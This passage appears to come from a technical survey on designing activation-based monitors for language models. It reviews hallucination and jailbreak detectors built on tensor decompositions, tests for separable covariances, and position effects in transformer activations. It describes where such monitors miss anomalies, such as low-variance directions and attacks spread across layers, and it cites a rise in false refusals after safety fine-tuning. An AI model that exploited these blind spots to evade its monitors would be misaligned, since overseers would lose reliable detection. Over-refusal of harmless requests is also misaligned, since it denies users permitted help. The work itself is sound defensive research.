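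These experiments show which directions a model needs to predict text, but an anomaly may lie in other directions. *Fresh in memory* (2025) offers a closer analogy, using models fine-tuned on two datasets one after the other. A linear probe on the activations could distinguish items from the two datasets, but the two groups overlapped completely when plotted along the two directions of greatest variance. The signal might still appear among the first 50 or 100 components, but a monitor that uses a small subspace would risk missing it.

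### LOTUS

LOTUS, which detects hallucinations (fluent answers that are factually wrong), is the most direct test of a Tucker model on transformer activations. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from TruthfulQA (817), TriviaQA (9,960), NQ-Open (3,610) and the English part of TyDiQA-GP (440). Each model gave ten answers of up to 64 tokens to every question, and an automatic comparison with reference answers labelled each answer correct or hallucinated.

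#### From activations to 896 numbers

Answers differ in length, so LOTUS first removes the token axis. For each layer and hidden coordinate it computes three summaries over the tokens of the answer:

- the maximum activation
- the 95th and 5th percentiles of the activation
- the 95th and 5th percentiles of the change from that layer to the next

It does this for nine layers, blocks 15 to 23. It centres every entry on its median, divides by a robust measure of spread and clips extreme values to keep a few huge activations from dominating the patterns. HOSVD finds separate layer and feature patterns for each summary, without using the labels. The cores have 5 × 64, 5 × 64 and 4 × 64 entries, 896 in total.

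In the last step, a random forest of 200 decision trees learns from labelled answers to distinguish the cores of hallucinated answers from those of correct ones. LOTUS never computes a distance from normal, so its results show whether a small Tucker core retains useful information but are only indirect evidence about anomaly detection.

#### Comparison with other detectors

Sharma and colleagues compared LOTUS with two other supervised detectors. ACT-ViT applies a small transformer to a grid of activations over layers and tokens. HARP projects each token's final-layer vector onto a subspace derived from the model's output weights. The table gives the average AUROC over five random splits.

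| Model and dataset | LOTUS | ACT-ViT | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 79.3% | 79.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 87.8% | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 91.7% | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | 87.9% | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 85.4% | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 89.2% | 89.1% | 79.6% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 84.7% | 87.8% | 82.5% |
| Llama, TyDiQA-GP | 82.5% | 79.4% | 75.0% |

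LOTUS outperformed HARP in every comparison and ACT-ViT in six of eight, though two of those six were near ties. ACT-ViT did better in both comparisons on TriviaQA, by far the largest dataset, which fits the usual pattern of a flexible model overtaking a restricted one as data increase. LOTUS's TriviaQA inputs took up 29 to 33 gigabytes of storage, compared with 106 to 122 for ACT-ViT.

All these figures come from splits that keep the ten answers to each question together. Allowing answers to the same question on both sides of the split raised the AUROC of LOTUS by 2.4 to 11.9 points, because a detector can then recognise the question instead of the error. The same problem arises when an alarm threshold is set on held-out texts that closely resemble the calibration texts.

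#### Does the tensor structure help?

Comparisons between ways of reducing the activations are more useful for designing a monitor than the ranking. In the next table, each method's output is the input to the same kind of random forest. The coefficients are from the projection for Qwen.

| Reduction | Coefficients | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
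| Tucker-2 | 1.15 million | 87.76% | 87.82% | 89.22% | 82.47% |
| Tucker-2, one layer pattern | 1.15 million | 88.04% | 87.41% | 89.07% | 81.32% |
| Flat PCA | 45.6 million | 88.09% | 87.45% | 88.42% | 81.96% |
| PCA on the best single layer | 5.28 million | 88.05% | 86.54% | 89.11% | 83.12% |
| Random projection | none | 82.87% | 85.38% | 84.32% | 77.24% |

With all the training data, Tucker-2 stays within 0.80 points of flat PCA while fitting a fortieth as many coefficients, so restricting the projection to a Kronecker product reduces performance very little on this task. The random projection is clearly worse, which shows that the choice of directions matters.

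Fewer coefficients should help most when data are scarce. Sharma and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the training questions, and Tucker-2 beat flat PCA in 11 of the 16 cases. Its largest lead was 5.06 points, for Qwen on TyDiQA-GP with 10% of the questions. On TruthfulQA with Llama, it led by 2.66 to 3.98 points at all four sizes. Flat PCA won the other five cases by at most 1.23 points.

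The three largest leads all came from training sets too small for flat PCA to supply all 896 features. Ten percent of the TyDiQA-GP questions gives only about 230 answers, and flat PCA can extract at most one component per answer from each summary. HOSVD can extract more because every answer contributes nine rows to the estimate of the feature patterns. The tensor model gains this advantage by using layers as extra samples, which is also what allows separable factors to be fitted with little data. Both methods carry the risk that nine similar layers add little new information.

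The results are less informative about the layer axis. A single layer pattern, which amounts to a weighted average over the nine layers, does about as well as five. PCA on the best single layer, or on the plain average of the layers, scores between 1.55 points below Tucker-2 and 0.65 above it. If one layer contains nearly everything the classifier needs, almost any treatment of the layer axis will score well. A weighted average also tends to cancel the differences between neighbouring layers, which are the main reason for scoring layers jointly. LOTUS keeps some of that information because it computes one of its summaries from the changes between layers before projecting. Used alone, this summary scored between 2.49 points below the full detector and 0.08 above it.

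Modelling token order added very little. In a Tucker-3 version, the researchers divided each answer into two, four or eight consecutive sections and also fitted patterns across the sections. The AUROC rose by at most 0.37 points, and with eight sections and eight patterns it fell in all four settings, by up to 1.51 points. The answers had at most 64 tokens, too few for much long-range structure, so these results don't show whether modelling token order would help a monitor that reads long conversations.

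#### What a label-free monitor could take from this

The choice of classifier affected the results more than the choice of projection. When logistic regression replaced the random forest, the AUROC of LOTUS fell by about 10 points for Qwen on NQ-Open and for Llama on TruthfulQA, and rose slightly on TriviaQA. A Mahalanobis distance is a different function of the core from either classifier and uses no labels to identify which deviations matter, so it is unlikely to reach the AUROC in these tables.

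More encouragingly, the spectra differed between correct and hallucinated answers. For Qwen on TyDiQA-GP, the top 64 of 3,584 directions by variance, computed separately for each group, held 65% to 66% of the variance of the maximum activations for correct answers, but only 52% to 56% for hallucinated ones. No other 64 directions can hold more of the hallucinated variance, so those fitted to correct answers must miss at least 44% of it, compared with about 35% of the variance for correct answers. The reconstruction error of a model fitted to correct answers might detect this difference without any labels. However, the gap shrank by almost half when both groups of answers came from the same questions, so part of it reflects the questions rather than the errors.

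Sharma and colleagues also trained a classifier on one model's cores and tested it on the other's. Tucker patterns are determined only up to rotation, so entry 7 of a Qwen core has no counterpart in a Llama core, and the unadjusted classifier's AUROC was between 44% and 64%. A linear map fitted to unlabelled pairs of cores, one from each model reading the same answer, brought the AUROC within 1.8 to 6.0 points of that of a classifier trained on the target model. A monitor would need new patterns, or at least a new map, whenever developers replace the model.

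### Jailbreak detection with CP factors

Two studies apply CP decompositions to jailbreaks. In *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2025) used 240 prompts for GPT-J, a transformer with 28 layers, and 400 for Mamba-2, which replaces attention with a recurrent mechanism. For each layer, they stacked the activations into an array indexed by prompt, token and hidden coordinate. The CP decomposition of this array gives each prompt a short list of component strengths. They trained ordinary classifiers on these strengths, using labelled examples, to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

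They measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In five-fold cross-validation, the best results were 94.5% for GPT-J's attention outputs at layer 26 and 94.2% for Mamba-2 at layer 32. Other results were much lower, down to 52.9% for GPT-J's layer outputs at layer 4. On the attention outputs, one of the four classifiers, a linear support vector machine, scored 77.1% at all six layers tested, which suggests that it learned little from the activations. They also computed the decomposition from all the prompts, so those later used for testing influenced the components. Kadali and Papalexakis call the findings preliminary, which seems right given how few prompts they used.

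*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) extended the method to eight models, with 20 components per layer, and reports consistently high F1 scores. It also tested an intervention on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. For each new prompt, the system projected every layer's activations onto the components learned earlier, estimated the probability of a jailbreak at each layer, and skipped the layers where that probability exceeded 0.7. On 200 held-out prompts, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the responses to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention parts of layers stopped 61 jailbreaks and left 92 harmless responses intact.

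The figure of 78 counts garbled or truncated answers as successes, so it is not a detection rate. The jailbreaks were also mostly role-play and override instructions, with none of the optimised character strings that attackers generate automatically. Neither study models layers jointly. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that some attacks escaped because they spread their influence over several layers without activating any one of them strongly. A joint score over layers should help most with such attacks, but nobody has run this experiment with one.

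### FlowLens

FlowLens, the PCA method in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, analyzes all layers together to study why fine-tuning on safety data makes models refuse harmless requests. As the share of safety examples rose from 0 to 40%, false refusals increased from 63% to 84%. The similarity between a leading principal direction and the same direction in a model trained without safety data fell from 1.0 to 0.85.

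The paper describes the method in two incompatible ways. The first is the flat PCA described earlier, applied to the concatenated final-token vectors of all layers. The second treats each layer of each prompt as a separate row of D numbers, which yields only one set of feature patterns for all layers. It also subtracts a single overall mean, so differences between the layers' average activations stay in the data. The leading components then largely describe which depth a vector comes from, and the published plots show the points sorted by depth. A monitor needs to subtract each layer's mean first, because a vector's depth does not indicate whether the text is unusual.

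FlowLens keeps three components. Its developers show that removing a prompt's question mark barely changes projections onto the first component, with a correlation above 0.98 at every layer across 450 prompts. This stability is useful for comparing models but could be a drawback for a monitor, since a score that is insensitive to small changes in the input may also be insensitive to the ones that matter. The developers acknowledge that the components they discard may contain important structure.

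## What brain imaging and spatiotemporal statistics found about separability

Neuroscientists and environmental statisticians have used separable covariances for decades and have tested the separability assumption on real data far more often than anyone has with transformers. They usually find that the assumption is false but often close enough to be useful.

### The same problem in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records them all every second or so, so each recording is a table of time points by voxels. Cai, Shvartsman and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating structured assumptions with probabilistic graphical models in fMRI data analysis*, explain that these tables are hard to analyse because the noise is correlated in both space and time,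 there are far more voxels than time points, and brains differ from person to person. Longer recordings are often not an option, because blood flow responds slowly and some experiments, such as a first viewing of a film, can't be repeated with the same person.

One dataset that Shvartsman and colleagues used has 186 time points and 2,000 voxels from each of 29 people. An unrestricted covariance for each person's 372,000 variables has 6.9 × 10¹⁰ distinct entries, compared with 2.0 million for a time factor and a voxel factor combined. Most multivariate fMRI methods avoid estimating so many entries by modelling noise correlations along one axis and assuming independence along the other.

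### Matrix-normal models of fMRI

Shvartsman and colleagues showed that several standard analyses become versions of one model if the noise has a separable covariance. The first is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how similar the brain's responses to different stimuli are. Its matrix-normal version is

Y = QW + E

where Y is the table of time points by voxels, Q holds the expected time course for each stimulus, W holds each voxel's response to each stimulus, and E is noise. The noise has a time factor Σ_t and a voxel factor Σ_v. The responses W have a stimulus factor U, which is what the researcher wants to know, and the same voxel factor Σ_v. The covariance of the data is then a single Kronecker product:

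(Σ_t + QUQᵀ) ⊗ Σ_v

If signal and noise had different voxel factors, the covariance would be a sum of two Kronecker products. Shvartsman and colleagues use one voxel factor for both, arguing that blood flow and the scanner shape signal and noise in the same way.

Shvartsman and colleagues compared their matrix-normal model with Bayesian RSA, which gives every voxel its own temporal noise. They used simulated recordings of 2,500 or 10,000 voxels, with noise that violated the assumptions of both models. The matrix-normal model was more accurate in most settings, with up to six times less error, and ran up to ten times faster. Bayesian RSA did better with few voxels, long recordings or a strong signal. They suspect that this is partly because the matrix-normal model cannot represent noise that differs between voxels.

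A second test paired resting-state scans from the 29 people with the stimulus times of an unrelated experiment, so a sound method should find no responses. For most people the matrix-normal model estimated U as almost zero, while ordinary and Bayesian RSA produced apparent structure.

The second analysis is the shared response model, which estimates a time course common to people who watched the same film. Shvartsman and colleagues tried one version with independent, equal noise and another with a separate variance for each voxel and correlations that fade over time. They fitted each version to all but one viewer and then reconstructed the remaining viewer's data. The second version reduced the error for viewers of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, using data from the ventral temporal cortex, but not for viewers of an episode of *Sherlock*, using data from the posterior medial cortex. Both versions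 usually reconstructed the data better than the original method, but their features were worse for identifying which image or scene a person was seeing or recalling, so a better model of the data doesn't guarantee better detection.

These experiments are weaker evidence for separability than they appear, because they all used a diagonal voxel factor and so did not test whether a Kronecker product describes correlations between voxels. The family also includes intersubject functional connectivity, which uses a full voxel factor, but Shvartsman and colleagues derived that version without testing it.

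More direct evidence comes from a finger-tapping experiment by Katanoda and colleagues, which Cai and colleagues describe. A model with separable noise fitted the data better than models with only temporal correlation or no correlation. The activations detected with it were also larger and centred more closely on the expected motor regions.

### Removing noise and defining normal

In the finger-tapping experiment, the covariance is a nuisance. The researcher wants the size β of a response with a known pattern x in the data y, and the standard estimate is

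β = xᵀΣ⁻¹y / xᵀΣ⁻¹x

The covariance Σ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so doubling it leaves β unchanged. If Σ has the wrong shape, the estimate is still right on average, but it is less precise and its error bars are wrong. Noise that the model omits is a bigger problem for RSA, because it can look like similarity between responses.

A monitor has no known pattern x to look for, so it relies entirely on the covariance to define what is normal. Doubling Σ halves every score, and an error in Σ along one narrow direction directly affects the score of any text that deviates in that direction. The success of separable models in fMRI shows that they are practical and can improve estimates, but a monitor needs a more accurate covariance than a brain researcher does.

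### Noise that differs between voxels, and waves that travel

Shvartsman and colleagues call separability a reasonable approximation for fMRI, while acknowledging that temporal correlations vary across the brain. To see the error this variation can cause, suppose successive standardized readings have a correlation of 0.8 in one voxel and 0.4 in another. A jump from 1 to −1 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 10 in the first voxel and 3.3 in the second. A separable model has to use one correlation for both voxels, and if that correlation is 0.6, it gives both jumps a squared distance of 5.

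Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) record voltages and magnetic fields around the head many times a second. The simplest noise model treats the noise covariance as one Kronecker product of a sensor factor and a time factor. This is reasonable if the background activity has the same rhythm everywhere. But if a 10 Hz rhythm at the back of the head is added to irregular activity across the whole head, and the two are independent and each separable, their combined covariance is a sum of two Kronecker products. MEG researchers have used such sums for this reason.

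Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, make a more fundamental objection. They argue that much cortical activity consists of waves travelling across the brain. Patterns with wavelengths of roughly 10 to 30 cm accounted for 62% of the variance in phase in MEG, 69% in EEG and 56% in recordings from the surface of the cortex. A simple travelling wave has the form

cos(αt + ζx + γ)

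where t is time, x is position and γ is the starting phase. Its peak moves, so the spatial pattern depends on the time, and no product of a function of t and a function of x can reproduce it.

This argument is about individual signals, and a covariance describes many signals together. Aston, Pigoli and Tavakoli (2015), in *Tests for separability in nonparametric covariance operators of random surfaces*, warn that separable data and separable covariance are different things, and the wave shows why. If γ is random, the covariance between readings a time u and a distance h apart is

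½ cos(αu) cos(ζh) − ½ sin(αu) sin(ζh)

These are two Kronecker products, and the second changes sign when the wave travels the other way. If waves travel in both directions equally often, the second term cancels and the overall covariance is exactly separable, even though the covariance for a single wave is not.

Alexander and colleagues describe such a mixture in the brain's response to notable events. Back-to-front waves are more dominant in children and adolescents, and front-to-back waves in older adults. Pooling the age groups could make the covariance look more separable than it is in either group. The same could happen with a calibration set that mixes several kinds of text.

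A covariance with the direction term cancelled also can't distinguish a standing wave, which rises and falls in place, from a travelling wave with the same total energy. Both get the same score, even if every normal example is a travelling wave.

### Full symmetry

Spatial statisticians have a name for the property that a one-way wave breaks. A covariance is fully symmetric if swapping the times of two readings never changes it:

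Cov(X(s, t), X(s′, t′)) = Cov(X(s, t′), X(s′, t))

Every separable covariance is fully symmetric, because both sides equal the same spatial entry times the same temporal entry.

Wind breaks this symmetry. Suppose two weather stations are 200 km apart, one due east of the other, and weather drifts east by 200 km a day without changing. Suppose also that the correlation between simultaneous readings at a distance h is exp(−h / 300 km). Today's weather in the west reaches the east tomorrow, so those two readings have a correlation of 1. Today's weather in the east and tomorrow's in the west come from places 400 km apart, so their correlation is only 0.26. A separable model multiplies the same-day correlation between the stations, 0.51, by the one-day correlation at a single station, also 0.51. This gives 0.26 for both pairs, so the model greatly understates how well today's weather in the west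 predicts tomorrow's in the east.

Attention in a left-to-right language model also carries information in only one direction, from earlier tokens to later ones at the next layer. Layer 5 at token 10 can therefore covary more strongly with layer 6 at token 11 than layer 5 at token 11 does with layer 6 at token 10. A separable covariance requires these two covariances to be equal for any given coordinate.

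A covariance can also be fully symmetric without being separable. The best-known example comes from the statistician Tilmann Gneiting. Constantinou, Kokoszka and Reimherr (2015), in *Testing separability of space—time functional processes*, use it in this form for readings a distance h and a time u apart:

C(h, u) = σ² / (a|u|^(2α) + 1)^τ · exp(−c h^(2γ) / (a|u|^(2α) + 1)^(βγ))

Here σ² is the variance, a and c set the scales of time and space, α and γ control smoothness, and τ controls how fast the covariance decays with time. β runs from 0 to 1 and measures the interaction between space and time. At β = 0 the exponential no longer depends on u, so the function is separable.

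With β = 1, α = ½ and all the other parameters equal to 1, the covariance at distance 1 is 37% of the covariance at distance 0 for readings at the same time, and 78% for readings three time units apart. The spatial correlations spread out as the time gap grows, whereas a separable model would keep the figure at 37%. Gneiting estimated β = 0.61 for daily wind speeds in Ireland. The formula depends only on the sizes of h and u, so it cannot describe drift.

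### Testing for separability

The classical test compares two likelihoods. For layers and hidden coordinates at one token, let S be the unrestricted sample covariance and A ⊗ C the best separable fit to n texts. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

n (D log|A| + L log|C| − log|S|)

and a large value counts against separability. S must be invertible, which requires n > LD. That would mean more than 131,072 texts, so the test is useless for full activation tables. The usual remedy is to reduce both axes to a few principal components first.

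Constantinou and colleagues instead test separability using the sum of squared differences between S and A ⊗ C. They simulated 100 recordings from Gneiting's model with β = 1 and kept two components per axis. This norm-based test rejected separability in 63% of simulations, compared with 54% to 56% for two versions of the likelihood-ratio test. With 200 recordings, the norm-based test rejected separability in 92% of simulations. A third test, which reweighted the differences, was unreliable. With four components per axis, it wrongly rejected separability for 98% of separable covariances.

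Applied to wind speeds from 11 Irish stations over 216 months, all the tests rejected separability overwhelmingly. The results were less uniform once Constantinou and colleagues had subtracted the average for each calendar month:

| Components per axis | p-value, likelihood ratio | p-value, norm-based |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Results from brain imaging and spatiotemporal statistics suggest that a separable component accounts for most of the variation, and that the non-separable remainder appears only when the test includes smaller components. This is especially bad for a monitor, because a separable model could pass a test restricted to the leading components and still be wrong in the low-variance directions, where the monitor's score is most sensitive.

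Aston and colleagues designed a separability test that doesn't need the full covariance. They estimate each factor by averaging over the other axis, which amounts to one flip-flop step with the other factor set to the identity. They then compare the sample covariance with the separable one only along the leading patterns of the separable fit. This takes little compute, but it checks only those patterns. Bagchi and Dette (2017), in *A test for separability in covariance operators of random surfaces*, object that the result can depend on how many patterns the user keeps. Their test holds one factor fixed, finds the best second factor with an explicit formula, and measures the squared distance between the covariance and this separable approximation. That distance is zero only if the covariance is separable. The test needs no projections and does not assume Gaussian data.

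### Measuring the size of the deviation

With enough data, a test will reject separability over even a tiny deviation, provided it can detect that kind of deviation at all. For example, two coordinates with unit variances might have a correlation of +0.05 at one layer and −0.05 at another, with no correlation between the layers. Ignoring these correlations would change a Mahalanobis distance by at most about 5%, but the likelihood-ratio statistic would grow by 0.005 per text. With 10,000 texts it would average about 55, far above the 5% significance threshold of 11.

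Dette, Dierickx and Kutta (2020), in *Quantifying deviations from separability in space-time functional processes*, point out that most published studies reject separability, and question the value of testing a hypothesis that everyone expects to be false. They estimate how far the covariance is from separable and give a confidence interval. Their most useful measure is

‖Σ − Σ_sep‖² / ‖Σ‖²

where Σ_sep is the closest separable matrix in squared error. This is the share of the squared norm that one Kronecker product leaves out, so it equals 20% for the earlier example in which one term kept 80%.

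A cruder separable approximation makes the data look less separable than they are. In a 4 × 4 example from Dette and colleagues, the closest separable matrix leaves out 9.1% of the squared norm. The approximation of Bagchi and Dette leaves out 10.8%, and averaging over each axis, as Aston and colleagues do, leaves out 12.5%.

Dette and colleagues compute a confidence interval for the measure from how much it fluctuates when recomputed on growing portions of the data. In simulations with 100 to 400 observations, nominal 95% intervals for the relative measure contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time. They also analysed 111 years of daily temperatures from seven German cities. For some groups of cities, the deviation was small enough to make a separable model reasonable, and with five stations that model needs about 96% less memory. In one of their examples, however, the deviation exceeded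 50%.

The same approach gives a more useful test, in which the researcher sets a tolerable deviation from separability, Δ, in advance and takes "the deviation is at least Δ" as the null hypothesis. Rejecting that hypothesis supports the separable model, with a known risk of error.

*Validating spatial-temporal separability for stationary processes* (Bai, Dette and Yuan, March 2026) extended this approach to data without independent repetitions, such as one long record from irregularly placed sensors. The paper assumes stationarity, meaning that the covariance depends only on the distance h and the time gap u. Its covariance estimates form a table with one row per distance and one column per time gap. The covariance is separable on this grid if the table has rank one, and the squares of the singular values after the first measure the deviation from separability. The theory also covers confidence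 intervals, tests against a threshold Δ and higher-rank approximations.

The simulations so far cover only the tests of exact separability, on 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 grids. When the covariance was separable, the tests rejected separability in 2.3% to 6.3% of runs, close to the intended 5%. For one of the three non-separable models, the rejection rate was only 22% to 72%, even though the datasets had 75 to 250 locations and 100 to 250 time points.

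### What activations would require

#### Many coordinates

With activations, a direct estimate of the deviation from separability would be mostly sampling noise. Suppose 131,072 variables are independent with equal variance, so that their true covariance is exactly separable. With 200 texts, the squared norm of the sample covariance is about 656 times that of the true covariance, and more than 99% of it would appear non-separable.

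The excess comes from multiplying each text by itself. A designer can avoid it by using only pairs of different texts. It also makes sense to whiten the texts with the fitted separable model first, so that narrow directions count as much as wide ones. Let z_i be held-out texts after whitening, rescaled to an average variance of 1, and let p be the number of variables. Then

v = (average of (z_iᵀz_j)² over all pairs i ≠ j) / p − 1

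estimates the variance of the core covariance's eigenvalues, which is zero for a separable covariance.

For Gaussian data with a separable covariance, 200 held-out texts give 19,900 pairs and a standard error of about 0.01. But errors in the fitted factors add about 0.07 to the measured deviation with 2,000 calibration texts, so a result of that size would not be evidence against separability.

A small v is not enough to trust a monitor, because a direction where normal texts vary much less than the model predicts can add only a limited amount to v. Overestimating the variance by a factor of 100 adds hardly more than overestimating it by a factor of 10, although anomalies in that direction would score ten times lower. Designers should therefore also check the narrowest directions individually. If u is a pattern over layers and w a pattern over coordinates, the variance of uᵀXw on held-out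 texts should match the variance that the separable model predicts. With 200 texts, the ratio of the two variances has a standard error of about 10%.

#### Dependent tokens

The method of Bai and colleagues would let a single text supply many pairs of tokens at each distance. But it requires correlations to fade to zero as the distance between tokens grows, which a shared subject or language would prevent. It is safer to treat whole texts as the independent units when splitting the data and calculating confidence intervals.

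Their table can still be adapted to test whether the position factor separates from the rest. Each row would hold the covariances for one pair of readings, where a reading is one coordinate at one layer, and each column would correspond to one gap between tokens. With 64 projected coordinates at each of 32 layers, there are 2,048 readings and 4.2 million rows. Twenty gaps would give 84 million numbers, which is easily manageable. The rows don't need the natural order that distances in space have.

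#### Unequal lengths

Dette and colleagues assume that every observation covers the same grid. Cutting all texts to the same length would satisfy this assumption but leave later tokens out of the measure. The table of token gaps can use texts of any length, provided that each text's products are averaged first so that long texts don't dominate. However, the table requires the covariance to depend only on the gap between tokens, not on their position in the text.

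## How covariance changes along token positions

The position factor B of a separable model averages over texts in which the same position holds different kinds of token. Position 40 can hold a noun in one text, a comma in the next and part of a number in a third, whereas a voxel is the same place in the brain in every scan.

Suppose two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.6 on nouns and −0.6 on function words such as "the" and "of", and each kind of word appears at position 40 half the time. The pooled correlation is then zero. Under the pooled covariance, a reading of (1.5, −1.5) has a squared distance of 4.5, when it should be about 11 for a noun and about 2.8 for a function word. The mix of words is much the same at position 41, so the pooled covariance can look separable even though it describes neither kind of word well.

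### Lining up tokens from different texts

Absolute position works best at the start of the text, where many models place a fixed marker. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces part of the position signal in Llama-3.2-3B's residual stream to this marker. Replacing the marker's embedding removed 40% of that signal at early positions. A left-to-right model computes the first token's activations from that token alone, so a fixed marker has identical activations in every text. Their covariance is therefore zero and has no inverse, so a monitor has to leave that position out. Further on, a token's position indicates how much context the model has read but gives very little information about the current word. Only long texts reach the later positions, so the statistics there come from a different mix of texts.

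Counting token positions from the end suits prompts, because chat prompts usually end with the same few markers, which open the assistant's turn. Min and colleagues, for example, read every layer at the last prompt token. This doesn't work while the model is generating text, because the final length isn't known yet.

Template tokens, such as the markers between speakers or around a tool's output, have the same role wherever they occur. Attention can carry information to them from the preceding text, but a monitor that reads only these tokens misses any information that isn't carried to them.

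Designers can also divide each text into a fixed number of equal sections, such as five, and average the activations within each. This handles unequal lengths, but averages can hide an anomaly, as in the toy case from *AP-OOD*. LOTUS gained almost nothing from dividing its short answers this way. Maxima and percentiles over all tokens need no alignment, but they stay the same if the activation vectors are shuffled across token positions.

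The final template tokens look like the best choice for checking prompts. A monitor that runs during generation has few options besides absolute position, perhaps grouped into broad ranges.

### Subtracting the means first

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation vector of text c at position t, separately for each layer, into four parts:

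h[c, t] = μ + pos[t] + ctx[c] + resid[c, t]

Here μ is the overall mean, pos[t] is the average at position t minus μ, ctx[c] is the average of text c minus μ, and resid[c, t] is the remainder.

The position part was large in older models. Song and Zhong divided its largest singular value by that of the activations after subtracting μ. The ratio, averaged over layers, was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, about 0.3 in BLOOM and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. The position part also had low rank, estimated at about 12 in GPT-2 and 9 in Llama 2.

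Even a modest effect of position on the mean matters if the designer subtracts only the overall mean. Suppose a coordinate averages +2 at odd positions and −2 at even ones, with a standard deviation of 1 at each position. Its variance around the overall mean of 0 is 5. If the score is the squared deviation divided by the variance, a reading of −2 at an odd position should score 16, because it is four standard deviations from that position's mean. With the overall mean and variance, it scores 0.8, the same as a normal reading of +2.

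Position means left in the data also disrupt the Kronecker structure. If the table of these means has rank r, it adds a term to the covariance that takes r² Kronecker products to represent, or 81 when r is 9. Subtracting a separate mean at every position removes this term.

The text part ctx[c] is different for every text, so it belongs in the covariance. Song and Zhong found that it clusters by topic. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between text parts was about 0.44 within a topic and 0.10 between topics. Because this part is constant along the text, it gives all pairs of tokens the same covariance. If it is uncorrelated with the remainder, and the remainder is separable, the covariance at one layer is

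11ᵀ ⊗ C_text + B ⊗ C_token

where 11ᵀ is a T × T matrix of ones. This is a single Kronecker product only if C_text and C_token are proportional (or if B is itself a multiple of 11ᵀ). They probably aren't, since topics and individual words tend to move activations along different directions. The sum still has a fast score, but C_text is hard to estimate from only a few hundred texts.

### What changes between early and late tokens

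In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether activation statistics stay the same across token positions. They made three measurements on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using samples from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code.

The researchers first measured the number of directions in use at each position. They scaled every activation vector to length 1, took the squared cosine similarity between vectors from different texts at the same position, and averaged it over all pairs. The reciprocal of that average is k if the vectors spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. The reciprocal rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly flat when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

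They also measured the cosine similarity between each token's activations and those of the tokens 5 to 20 places before it, and found that the similarity depended on the token's position as well as the distance between the tokens. They then projected each token's activations onto the space spanned by the activations of earlier tokens in the same text. With 500 earlier tokens, the projection captured up to 80% of the variance.

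| Finding | Assumption it contradicts | Can a general position factor B absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tokens span most of the variance | Tokens are independent | Yes |
| Similarity depends on position as well as distance | B is a Toeplitz matrix (constant along each diagonal) | Yes |
| The number of directions grows | All positions share the feature factor C | No |

A general B has a separate entry for every pair of positions, so it can represent any pattern of correlations between them. The simple formula ρ^|t − t′| can't, although letting ρ vary with position would make it more flexible. But B can only rescale C from one position to another, so the number of directions in which the modeled activations vary is the same at every position.

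The cost of ignoring this is easy to compute for two uncorrelated coordinates and two uncorrelated positions. Suppose coordinate 2 hardly varies early in a text:

| | True variance | Variance in the best separable fit |
|---|---|---|
| Early, coordinate 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Early, coordinate 2 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Late, coordinate 1 | 1 | 2.08 |
| Late, coordinate 2 | 1 | 0.66 |

An early reading of 1 in coordinate 2 should score 10 but scores 4.8. Normal late readings in the same coordinate score 1.5 on average instead of 1.

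#### Means again

Lubana and colleagues did not subtract position means before the first two measurements, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the variance is always spread evenly across 100 directions, and a mean vector perpendicular to them accounts for half the squared length of early activations but only a fifth of late ones. The measured number of directions would then rise from 4 to 22, even though the shape of the covariance hasn't changed. A shrinking mean would also lower the cosine similarity between tokens. Neither effect would appear in a monitor that subtracts position means.

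Independent evidence suggests that the growth is real. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded Llama 3.2-1B's activations on 262,144 Pile texts at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. For each layer and position, they trained a network to compress the activations into binary codes and measured the entropy of the codes, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the variation between texts. A constant mean adds nothing to this entropy. The entropy rose with position and then levelled off, later in deeper layers. The change with position therefore depends on the layer, which a product of separate layer and position factors can't represent.

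Entropy doesn't always grow, though. In prompts that gave examples of a sentiment-classification task before the question, the entropy at the last token fell as the number of examples increased. Cho and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the model to discard information irrelevant to the task. A covariance fitted to ordinary prose at position 500 could therefore be wrong at the same position in a prompt full of examples.

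#### How predictable a token is

The 80% figure overstates what a monitor could predict. The projection uses the current token to calculate the best weights for the earlier ones, whereas a forecast must use weights fixed in advance. Some of the overlap would also occur by chance. If the variance were spread evenly over Llama's 4,096 dimensions, 500 random directions would capture 12% of it, and more if a few directions dominated.

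Lubana and colleagues also used Gemma-2-2B to train an attention-based predictor that reconstructs each token from a learned mixture of earlier ones. On its own, the predictor explained 29% of the variance on stories, 33% on code and 40% on web text. Even this predictor uses the current token to decide which earlier tokens to mix.

### Features that persist for different lengths of time

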